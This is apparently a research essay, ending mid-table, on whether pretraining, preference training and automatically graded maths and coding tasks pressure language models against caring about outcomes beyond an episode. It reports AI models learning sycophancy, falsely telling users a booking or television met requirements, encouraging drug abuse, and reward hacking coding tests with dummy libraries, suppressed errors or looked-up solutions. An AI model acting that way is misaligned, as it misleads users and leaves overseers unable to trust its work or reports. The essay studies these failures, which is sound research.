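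To measure how much predicting the next token competes with storing information for later ones, Monea and colleagues added an extra step after each token, so that one step could store the information while the other made the prediction. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million weights and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. Part of the improvement came from the extra computation. Separating the two jobs lowered the loss by about 0.02 at every size compared with a control model that had the same extra step but used it for both jobs. This reduction is close to the local bonus in GPT-2, though the two experiments measure different things. Its similarity across sizes suggests that the loss added by doing both jobs at once did not grow with scale, at least up to 1.7 billion weights.

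In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning inside trained models. They counted a model as planning only if it represented a future word, and that representation both caused the model to produce the word and shaped the words leading up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-weight model usually chose "an" when it was correct. That model did worse when the researchers suppressed its representation of the planned word. Even the large models seldom planned far ahead when writing rhyming couplets.

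Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similarly short range in ordinary text. They used a simple classifier to predict future tokens from the hidden states of three large models. By eight tokens ahead, the classifier did no better than guessing from how common each token was. In couplets, they could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched and used the original rhyming word instead.

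How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on what the text requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared sentences generated from a grammar with puzzles about finding a path between two points. The model's early computation contained information mainly about the next few tokens in the sentences, but it also contained a good deal about later steps in the paths. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that information about later tokens falls sharply with distance when models generate random samples.

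Developers can lengthen this range. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a model make several internal predictions before committing to the next token, and trained those predictions against the next several tokens of the true text. The model got better at mazes and Sudoku. But the extra tokens came from the same fixed document, so the change gave the model no way to influence anything after it.

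None of this research bears directly on beyond-episode goals. A model that prepares for "accountant" lowers its loss within the sequence, much as digging for the buried chest earns coins within the ten minutes. The off-diagonal terms stop at the last token, so they can't give a model goals that extend beyond it.

### Stories about patience

Pretraining documents describe many people who give up something now for something later, such as by saving for retirement or training for a marathon. They also describe people who spend the money or skip the training, and a model has to predict both kinds of behaviour. If 70% of the characters in some situation choose to wait, the best prediction gives waiting a probability of 70%, and training lowers the model's estimate if it is 90%. When a particular character spends the money, a model that gave spending a higher probability has a lower loss, even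 if the decision was foolish.

Counting the future-oriented passages in a corpus would therefore show how many examples of patience a model had to learn from, not a conflict rate. Those examples could affect the goals the model has when reinforcement learning begins. *Non-myopia stories* suggests, for example, that a model might learn to imitate people with long-term goals and then go on pursuing those goals itself.

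Researchers have tested how finished models trade money now against money later, and they usually summarize the answers as a discount rate, which is higher for someone less willing to wait. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 immediately and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The choices best matched annual interest rates between 3.8% for GPT-5 mini and 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 11.3%. Most models were fairly consistent, and in a further test with six of them, changing the user's name made almost no difference.

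*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a standard psychological questionnaire. It assumes that a delayed reward is worth amount / (1 + *kD*) today, where *D* is the delay in days and *k* is the discount rate. The human comparison group had a *k* of about 0.013, and the models' rates were three to eight times lower. By this formula, $100 in a year is worth about $17 today to the people and between $39 and $63 to the models. At the interest rates in *EconEvals*, it would be worth roughly $90 to $96.

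The two sets of models were different, and a year is longer than the delays such questionnaires normally use, but the discrepancy is large enough to cast doubt on any single figure for how patient language models are. Other results add to that doubt. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose or the delay shortened. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompted to think about the future.

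Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could take a deadline into account when choosing between two sums of money. They offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline of between one and five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading commercial models chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time. The researchers could also push Qwen3-4B towards short-term or long-term answers by changing its hidden states directly, so the model had the means to produce both.

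These tests can't isolate the influence of pretraining text, because the models had also gone through later training. They also provide little evidence about whether a model would sacrifice its own reward. A model gives up nothing by recommending that a user wait a year for $110, and when *EconEvals* gave models an interest rate to apply, they followed it in at least 94% of cases.

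## Preference comparisons: immediate approval against later consequences

In pretraining, the document supplies the right answer. In a preference comparison, a rater (a paid worker, a user or another model) picks the better of the model's two responses to a prompt, such as a question about which television to buy. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, to many thousands of these choices. A standard formula links the scores to the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B:

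P(A beats B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. Once the scores predict the raters' choices well, the model writes new responses, and the reward model's scores for them serve as the reward. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains the model on the pairs themselves.)

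The episode ends when the rater chooses a response in DPO, or when the reward model scores a new response in training that uses one. A person might never read that new response. In both cases, the episode ends before a user could act on the advice.

The episode can even end before the conversation does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers normally collect a preference only on the last response in a conversation. When they collect one on every response, the conversation continues from the chosen response, and each turn commonly becomes a separate training prompt. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had crowdworkers compare responses turn by turn in this way for its public dataset HH-RLHF. An answer that leads the user to ask a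 much better question two messages later gets no extra reward for it unless the rater anticipated this.

A single response can do almost nothing for an aim unrelated to the user, such as more paperclips in the next century. The model could end its advice about televisions with a plea to buy paperclips, but at most a few raters would read it, and the plea would probably make the response lose the comparison. Advice can affect the user's later welfare much more. If the model has that welfare as a goal, the goal conflicts with reward whenever the rater prefers the response that serves the user worse later. Most developers want a model to care about how its users fare later, so this training pressure can work against a long-range goal worth keeping.

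### A false claim about a television

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give an example. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution at the lowest possible price, and asks a shop's chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see the specifications and the customer can't. Liang and colleagues score a purchase as −1 if the item fails the requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If option B turns out to lack 8K, the scores are:

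| Customer's choice | Price | What the chatbot can see | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| Option B | $1,010 | Resolution not specified | −1 |
| Option C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

One version of the chatbot falsely told the customer that B had 8K resolution, while another recommended C. At the end of the conversation, the first answer looks better because the customer seems to have saved $428. The customer regrets the purchase only when the television arrives. If they compare the two answers before then, they are likely to prefer the false one, and training makes claims like it more common.

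A model that cared about the buyer's later satisfaction would have recommended C and lost the comparison. So would a model that cared only about giving a true answer, though that kind of honesty is not a beyond-episode goal. The update pushes against both motives. If a model learns to give misleading advice in an experiment, that result alone can't show that training weakened its concern for later outcomes, because training may have weakened its honesty instead.

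### What the open datasets contain

Most recorded conversations with chatbots are short. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of about a million conversations each, consist of one message and one reply. In the medical chatbot logs that *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analyses, the figure is 81.5%. These records end before the user has done anything with the answer, so even a rater who read all of one would learn nothing about the consequences. Some researchers deliberately collect longer conversations. In *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset that mixes text and images, 42% of the items have five or more turns.

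The share of requests whose consequences come later depends heavily on the definition. Suh and Chang used a language model to label the conversations in three collections:

| Label | WildChat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 37% | 35% | 36% |
| Education and knowledge | 60% | 49% | 58% |
| Business and society | 38% | 30% | 46% |
| Advice, guidance and recommendations | 29% | 29% | 57% |

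One conversation can have several labels, so the rows can't be added up. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a much narrower definition, counting only people who ask what they should do in their own lives. About 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations met this definition. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, so health guidance was about 1.6% of all conversations and financial guidance well under 1%.

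Coursework is more common than either. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounted for 55–64% in each country, and work and coursework each made up roughly a fifth. A student may be delighted with an essay the model wrote but learn less than if the model had made them write it.

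Anka Reuel, who co-leads a project that pools public conversation data, complains in MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that outsiders can't check the companies' figures. The public datasets also aren't interchangeable. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to predict which of seven datasets a conversation came from, based only on the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing, and it correctly identified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations. A share measured in WildChat may therefore be badly wrong for HH-RLHF.

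None of these shares is a conflict rate. A question about medication produces a conflict only if the two responses would affect the user's health differently and the rater picks the worse one:

conflict rate per comparison = *s* × *d* × *w*

Here *s* is the share of requests with later consequences, *d* is the share of those in which the two responses differ in their later effects, and *w* is the share of those in which the rater picks the worse response. If, for illustration, *d* is a half and *w* is a fifth, the conflict rate is 0.6% using Anthropic's 6% for *s*, and 3.7% using the 37% for health and relationships in WildChat. The conflict rate can't exceed *s*, but only if *s* includes every kind of later consequence, such as code that fails a year after it was requested. The rate could be zero whatever the value of *s*, since raters could in principle choose correctly every time.

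Audits of raters' preferences give some idea of *w*. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, people mostly reward clarity, thoroughness, accuracy and conciseness, according to *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025). Those qualities usually help the user later as well, but agreement with the user may not. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by grading responses to users' claims in three preference datasets.

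| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred response agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one response was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. The preference is weak, and much of it is harmless because the user is often right.

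Cases where the user is wrong are closer to real conflicts, and the datasets differ a lot on them. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin in favor of agreement was 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. As the stakes went from low to high, the margin for all claims doubled from 8 points to 16 in Chatbot Arena but fell from 13 to 3 in HH-RLHF. So *w* seems to depend on the raters and their instructions, and a figure from one dataset can't be applied to another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement rather than harm, since no one followed the users afterwards, and their automatic grader's errors would need correcting before its labels could be used as counts.

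### Judging with hindsight

Liang and colleagues tested the effect of showing the judge the outcome before it compares two chatbots. They built three advice tasks on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options, each with a price and eight features that the chatbot could look up. A large model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy, if anything, and rated one service above the other. Each task produced 10,000 comparisons for training two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

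With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared the services straight after the conversations. With "partial hindsight", it first learned whether the thing it had bought met its requirement. ("Oracle hindsight" gave it the full set of information about the outcome.)

The method uses hindsight because a customer who rates a service immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can distort that prediction. An immediate rating therefore reflects the purchase's expected utility under the customer's beliefs, while a hindsight rating reflects its expected utility under a simulation that doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still influence which television the customer buys, but not whether that television has 8K resolution.

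Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction and true utility on a scale from −1 to 1. For Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, the results were:

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (uses a reward model) | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, because only those purchases score below zero. Hindsight cut the gap between satisfaction and utility from 1.68 to 0.23. It also worked when the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, although utility was then only 0.12. The pattern was the same for Llama-3-8B with restaurants and courses.

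Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online to see whether people react the same way. Half shopped with a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half with one trained on partial hindsight.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
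| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for training pressure. Before they learned the outcome, people rated the more truthful chatbot only 0.05 points lower, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. Among these participants, good advice would have lost hardly any reward. The harm to users can therefore be large even where the pressure towards it is slight. The purchases were imaginary, so "regret" here means choosing to return an item after hearing that it failed. Participants received a requirement, chose from a few set questions and read replies that the researchers had generated in advance.

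Partial hindsight doesn't remove every conflict between immediate approval and later consequences. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a $950 model and didn't mention a suitable one at $770. The customer later learned that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, but never found out that a suitable model was available for $180 less.

Hindsight also covers only a limited period. Suppose each day counts for γ times as much as the day before, and the judge sees *N* days ahead. A bound that Liang and colleagues derive implies that the judge can miss as much as γ^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. If γ is 0.99, a judge with a month of hindsight could miss up to 73% of that difference, and one with a year up to about 2.5%.

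None of this extends the episode to include later events in the real world. The method uses a forecast in place of the outcome, as does the programmer who scores features by guessing how many users they will bring. A model could do well under this method by optimizing for customers' welfare, or by optimizing only for what the simulation will show the judge.

### Rewards from users

Some developers train on ratings from users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, users disliked hearing that a ticket booking had failed, so the model learned to say it had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement for habits such as drug abuse, and the model learned to provide it.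 In a third, it learned extreme political flattery. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although in most settings the model had shown almost none at the start. Williams and colleagues name short-sightedness as one reason users give such ratings, because users respond before the harm arrives.

Their remaining setting suggests that a slightly longer conversation won't necessarily help. Users asked whether to try something harmful, acted on the advice, then rated the chatbot again. The simulation gave them a good experience at first, so the model learned to encourage them and leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, but the same reasoning applies wherever the pleasure comes before the next rating and the damage after it.

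They also varied how common exploitable users were. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from hints in their background and changed how it responded to them. This suggests that even rare conflicts shouldn't be ignored. However, the model still gave the other 98% appropriate advice, much as before, which counts a little against the idea that a handful of conflicts would change a model's concern for users in general.

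Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Williams and colleagues designed the users to be exploitable, so their results show what training does when such conflicts arise, but not how often they arise with real users.

### The GPT-4o update

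In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on people's immediate reactions.

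The case is consistent with a conflict between users' immediate approval and their later welfare, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company also described its explanation as an early assessment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often users gave a thumbs-up to a response that served them badly. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

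OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". If that means asking users weeks later and training on their answers, the episode becomes weeks long, and the reward starts to reflect later outcomes that it now misses. (Training on live signals from products that people use all day, such as coding assistants, could also let one conversation affect the reward for another.) If it means better predicting what users will think later, the episode stays as short as before. OpenAI's other commitments mostly concern finished models, such as testing for sycophancy before release and being willing to block a launch over a model's behaviour. These checks can prevent a bad model's release, but they don't change the reward used to train it.

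### Raters with written guidelines

This may be out of date, because raters no longer just pick the response they like. Many follow written instructions to value a user's long-term wellbeing. For example, Anthropic's researchers recently found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships, so they wrote artificial training conversations in which users push back against Claude's advice. Claude produced two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. In a stress test on relationship guidance, the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed other things between the two models and doesn't claim that the new training caused the whole improvement.

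The objection is partly right. If the guidelines are good and the rater can check the facts, the rater will prefer the honest recommendation of the $1,438 television, and the conflict in that comparison disappears. Training may then reward concern for the customer's future, or at least the appearance of it. But the update still depends only on the rater's judgement. A model whose goal is to help the user and a model whose goal is to get a good grade will usually write the same caring response and earn the same reward. Their responses differ when the rater is wrong about what will help, and the model whose goal is a good grade then earns more reward.

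Badly chosen guidelines can add conflicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grading rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained using rubrics that downplayed those values. The researchers had chosen the values because they expected them to mislead an automatic judge, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. The danger is therefore specific to certain wordings, and developers can test for it in advance.

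It is harder to test whether a well-meaning grader is right about a user's future. Anthropic's transcripts don't show what people did with Claude's advice, so the company has suggested interviewing them afterwards.

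## Maths and coding tasks with automatic grading

A program can grade a maths answer without predicting how it will affect anyone later. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical check. The program tidies up the model's final answer, compares it with a reference answer, and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise. The model then starts the next problem afresh, so nothing it wrote for one problem can help or hinder it on the next.

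Automatic checks can be wrong. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which describes training on 21,200 maths problems, reports that a rule-based check rejected a noticeable share of correct answers, so the developers had a second model recheck every answer it marked wrong. Such mistakes add noise to the reward but are unrelated to later outcomes.

### The letter instead of the answer

A model in maths training has no files to alter and no user to advise, so it can serve a later outcome only by using its attempt for something other than the answer. A conflict between reward now and a later outcome would therefore have to resemble Carlsmith's example, in which the model writes a letter instead of working on its five-minute problem.

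The letter would be an even stranger choice in real training, because the check needs a reference answer, so somebody has usually solved the problem already. A model whose goal is to get the problem solved will also nearly always do best by solving it. Carlsmith suggests that "solve the math problem I've been given" is a natural goal for a model trained this way to learn, and that the model might keep that goal after the five minutes are up. Training on ordinary maths problems would almost never distinguish that goal from one that ends with the five minutes, because both lead the model to do the same work.

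Suppose a model with an unrelated aim writes a 300-word letter about paperclips, or about 400 tokens, before working on a maths problem. Attempts in Olmo 3's training averaged 14,628 tokens, so the letter would take up less than 3% of an average attempt. Like other wasted thought, it lowers the reward only if it makes the model miss the right answer. So in maths, most of the pressure against long-range goals comes from the effort they divert from the problem, and that pressure is slight.

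Before training the smaller of its two reasoning models, the Allen Institute had the model try each problem eight times and removed those it solved more than five times. On the harder problems that remain, a little lost effort is more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, so its effect is probably larger than it would be on easy problems.

### What developers train on

In early 2026, the research organization Epoch AI published an article by Barber and Denain based on answers from 18 people at companies that build training environments or train models with them. Maths and coding were the first domains and are still the most common, but one interviewee thought "math might be shrinking". Another said maths tasks are easy to create but do less to improve a model's other abilities. Demand for coding tasks remained strong, and tasks based on office work were growing quickly.

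Many maths tasks need no environment. A coding environment often holds just one task, because setting up another repository takes little work, whereas a simulated spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. If an agent tidied the repository in a one-task environment, no later task would benefit.

The grader is usually a program, such as a set of tests, or a language model with a list of criteria. Several interviewees wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because the model learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt. One said a developer might drop a task once the pass rate reached about 70%.

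The interviewees also said that developers reuse successful attempts as examples for other models to imitate. A letter about paperclips could in principle reach a later model this way, but only if the attempt containing it also gave a correct answer and so earned the reward.

Some developers publish counts of their tasks. The table combines figures from *Olmo 3* with those from *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from JetBrains, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on two large models from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

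| Training mix | What the shares count | Maths | Coding | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | 104,869 prompts | 29% | 22% | 49% |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report*, reasoning version | 259,000 prompts | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | Tasks in the mix | None listed | 68% | 32% |

In the first two mixes, "other" is mostly chat, puzzles and exercises in following exact instructions. In Xiaomi's, it is mostly visual design and the use of office tools. In one JetBrains dataset, the model solves maths problems by running Python code. JetBrains counts this dataset under both maths and coding, so the two categories together make up slightly less than half of its mix.

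NVIDIA's recent training mixes vary by stage. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 93,244 tasks that NVIDIA released with an earlier, smaller model. About 22,000 are maths problems, and only one of the seven subsets, a workplace assistant, involves more than one turn. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more specialized stage, in which NVIDIA trained a reasoning model for its final model to learn from. That mix was 90% science questions, 5% maths and 5% competition programming. NVIDIA trained a separate model for agentic work only on terminal, software and search tasks, and allowed up to two hours for each attempt.

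Other developers list only their agentic tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 85,267 such tasks, of which 24,667 involve software repositories, 5,908 running code in a notebook and 50,275 searching the web. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier Xiaomi model, lists 90,000 tasks for coding agents.

Isolated maths and coding tasks make up about half of some recent mixes, and coding alone makes up about two-thirds of Xiaomi's. Prompt counts understate how much of the training is agentic coding, because those attempts are so long. An average attempt in Xiaomi's mix is 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, compared with fewer than 15,000 in Olmo 3's. A shift from maths to coding raises the number of tasks in which reward now could conflict with outcomes later, because a model working in a repository has more ways to neglect later users than one solving a maths problem.

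### Repositories in disposable containers

A coding agent produces code that could outlast the attempt, but in most training it doesn't. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how DeepSeek builds coding tasks from public GitHub repositories and from the coding sessions of its employees and partners. One agent picks a starting point in the project's history, designs a change and specifies what a correct version must do. A second agent prepares the repository, instructions and tests in an isolated container, deletes anything that would give the solution away, and saves the result as an image that the trainer can reload.

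Xiaomi keeps a repository's version history only up to the task's starting point and blocks the container's network access so that the agent can't copy the published fix. These precautions also give the agent's work almost no way to reach anyone.

Many of these tasks may have no later user, because they come from old reports of bugs that the project's maintainers fixed long ago. Models sometimes seem to realize this. In one attempt that Xiaomi recorded at a task from Sphinx, a documentation tool, the model reasoned that later versions had probably fixed the issue and went looking for them. A model that concludes this has no reason to give up reward for the maintainers' sake. However, Xiaomi chose the example to illustrate cheating, so it doesn't show how often models think this way.

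Xiaomi also builds tasks from its own employees' requests. The employees did want these changes, but they won't receive the version the agent writes in training either. As in the earlier coding example, a model that mistakes such a request for a live one can still lose reward for their sake.

### When the better patch earns less

One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions pass the tests but some involve better engineering decisions. A tidy patch that passes gets the same reward as a messy one, so the reward conflicts with the maintainer's interests only if the tidy patch is less likely to pass or if the extra work reduces the reward.

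Tests that are too strict have this effect most directly, because they can fail a patch that does what the user asked for. Xiaomi looks for such tests by having a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent reads the attempts, decides which meet the specification, and compares its verdicts with the test results. When it finds a correct solution that failed the tests, Xiaomi reviews the task and revises or removes tests that enforce requirements not in the specification. Xiaomi does this to make the reward more accurate, but it also removes conflicts.

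How much reward an agent loses by refusing to reproduce a harmful behaviour depends on the scoring. NVIDIA's newest set of 2,847 competition programming problems gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. JetBrains uses the fraction of tests passed as the reward for its own collection of coding tasks. If an agent fails one test in ten because it refuses, it loses the entire reward under NVIDIA's rule and a tenth of it under JetBrains's.

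When the honest solution is hard, a model can earn more reward by cheating weak tests. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a 2025 essay, recounts a case from one of OpenAI's training runs. The agent had to repair a codebase until all its tests passed. When it hit an error involving Pandas, a data-handling library, it wrote a dummy version of Pandas. It then replaced 19 other files with dummies until the tests passed. Anyone who used that code later would have been worse off than with an honest failure. If honest repairs pass the tests in 40% of attempts and dummies pass in 95%, a model that insists on honest repairs for the user's sake loses 0.55 of a reward per attempt on average.

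Milder versions of this may be much more common. Xiaomi examined patches from models it had trained on test results alone, and read them as a maintainer would. As training went on, the models increasingly added code for situations that might never arise, suppressed error messages and loosened checks on input. These habits make a patch more likely to pass tests that the model can't see, but they also make the code harder to maintain. This is the best evidence of a real conflict in coding tasks, because the models seem to have learned to write worse code from the reward itself. However, the evidence comes from Xiaomi's own reading of the patches, and nobody had to maintain the code afterwards. *MiMo-V2.6* also doesn't report what share of patches the trend affected.

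### Grading for quality

As a remedy, Xiaomi had another model grade the patches for qualities such as precision, small size and consistency with the rest of the codebase. Xiaomi uses two methods on different tasks.

On some tasks that the model usually passes, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by two scores, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the agent reached it. Suppose the scores multiply to 1 for a tidy patch and 0.5 for a messy one. The tidy patch then earns more reward on average as long as it is more than half as likely to pass as the messy one. With tests alone, it would earn less if it were even slightly less likely to pass.

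On most other coding tasks, the grader compares the attempts with one another and shifts credit between those that passed. Suppose eight of sixteen attempts pass. Ordinarily, each pass would have an advantage of 0.5 and each failure an advantage of −0.5. If the grader gives four messy passes half the weight of four tidy ones, the advantages become:

| Attempt | Tests alone | With the grader |
|---|---|---|
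| Tidy patch that passes | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Messy patch that passes | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Any patch that fails | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The messy patch still has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely and makes a tidy patch that fails less likely. The grader therefore helps most when both approaches can pass. When only the messy one can pass, the conflict remains unless the grader finds proof that the agent relied on a leaked answer, in which case the reward drops to zero.

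Xiaomi reports that models trained with this grader wrote smaller patches that were easier to maintain. The grader still judges the code before anyone uses it, so its judgement is a forecast of what a maintainer would want, much like that of a rater with good guidelines.

Extra work for the maintainer can also reduce an agent's reward through a length penalty. When enough attempts at a task pass, Xiaomi can deduct reward from a passing attempt that is much longer than the other passing attempts. An agent that documents its changes or fixes a related bug may therefore receive less reward than one that stops as soon as it expects the tests to pass.

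Some of the pressure towards tidy code comes from training examples rather than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* to imitate recorded attempts at GitHub issues, excluding attempts that had debugging code in the final patch or never ran the tests. A model can learn good habits from such examples and keep them as long as they don't lower its reward during reinforcement learning.

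### Why reward-hacking rates are not conflict rates

Researchers have measured cheating by agents on coding tasks much more than they have measured whether agents write code that people can maintain. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several recent rates of cheating. The table adds an older figure from the evaluator METR and Xiaomi's figure from training.

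| Who measured it | What they counted | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Any attempt by o3 to reward hack | 1–2% | All attempts at tasks in two benchmarks |
| METR, early 2026 | Any attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 to reward hack | About 80% | Attempts at tasks in an early version of one benchmark, MirrorCode |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 looking up a known solution | 63% | Successful attempts among 731 on SWE-bench Pro |
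| Transluce, August 2026 | Severe cases of overstating success or evading review | Nearly 2% | Transcripts of people using coding agents |
| Xiaomi, October 2026 | Confirmed reward hacking | Under 2% | Attempts in the final training runs |

The range from 1% to 80% mostly reflects differences in the tasks and in what the researchers counted. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an extreme case in which researchers built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. Because every task in such a test is designed this way, the result shows what models do when honesty conflicts with reward, but not how often that conflict arises in training. Rogero notes that some studies found more cheating in more capable models and another found less, so there is no clear trend.

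Only Xiaomi's figure comes from training. Its rate was low, but before training Xiaomi had repeatedly used an agent to find exploits in the environments and closed them, until the agent could find no more. Even so, a 2% rate would mean about 500 of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each update. Other developers may start with worse environments. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes training on many public environments, reports problems with nearly all of them, including reward hacking and incomplete instructions.

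A reward hack doesn't have to conflict with a user's later welfare. When Claude Opus 4.8 looked up a published solution, it often found the one written by the project's own maintainers, which may have been better for a later user than anything the model would have written itself. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. That definition suits a test of ability, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone is worse off later.

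Conflicts can also occur without a reward hack. A patch that suppresses error messages might pass the tests, stay within the rules and cause trouble for years, but an auditor looking for stolen answers or altered tests wouldn't count it. A hacking rate also leaves out cases where an agent could have earned the reward this way but didn't, which a conflict rate has to include.

In training, the harm is also usually hypothetical. The dummy version of Pandas would hurt a real user, but the trainer discards the container. The change to the model's weights lasts, however, and may matter well beyond the task. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. If the effects of rewarded shortcuts spread this widely, a few conflicts in coding tasks could change a model's behaviour elsewhere. The finding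 doesn't show whether such a model's goals depend more or less on what happens after the episode, because deception and sabotage can serve goals within the episode or beyond it.

### Three tasks and three goals

The entries below are judgements about how often a conflict would arise in three typical tasks, for the three goals in the earlier coding example. They are based on how the tasks work, not on a count of conflicts.

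| Task | Later welfare of the person who asked | Reward in future episodes | Paperclips in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths problem | Almost never | Rarely | Almost never |
| Bug fix with thorough tests | Sometimes | Rarely | Almost never |
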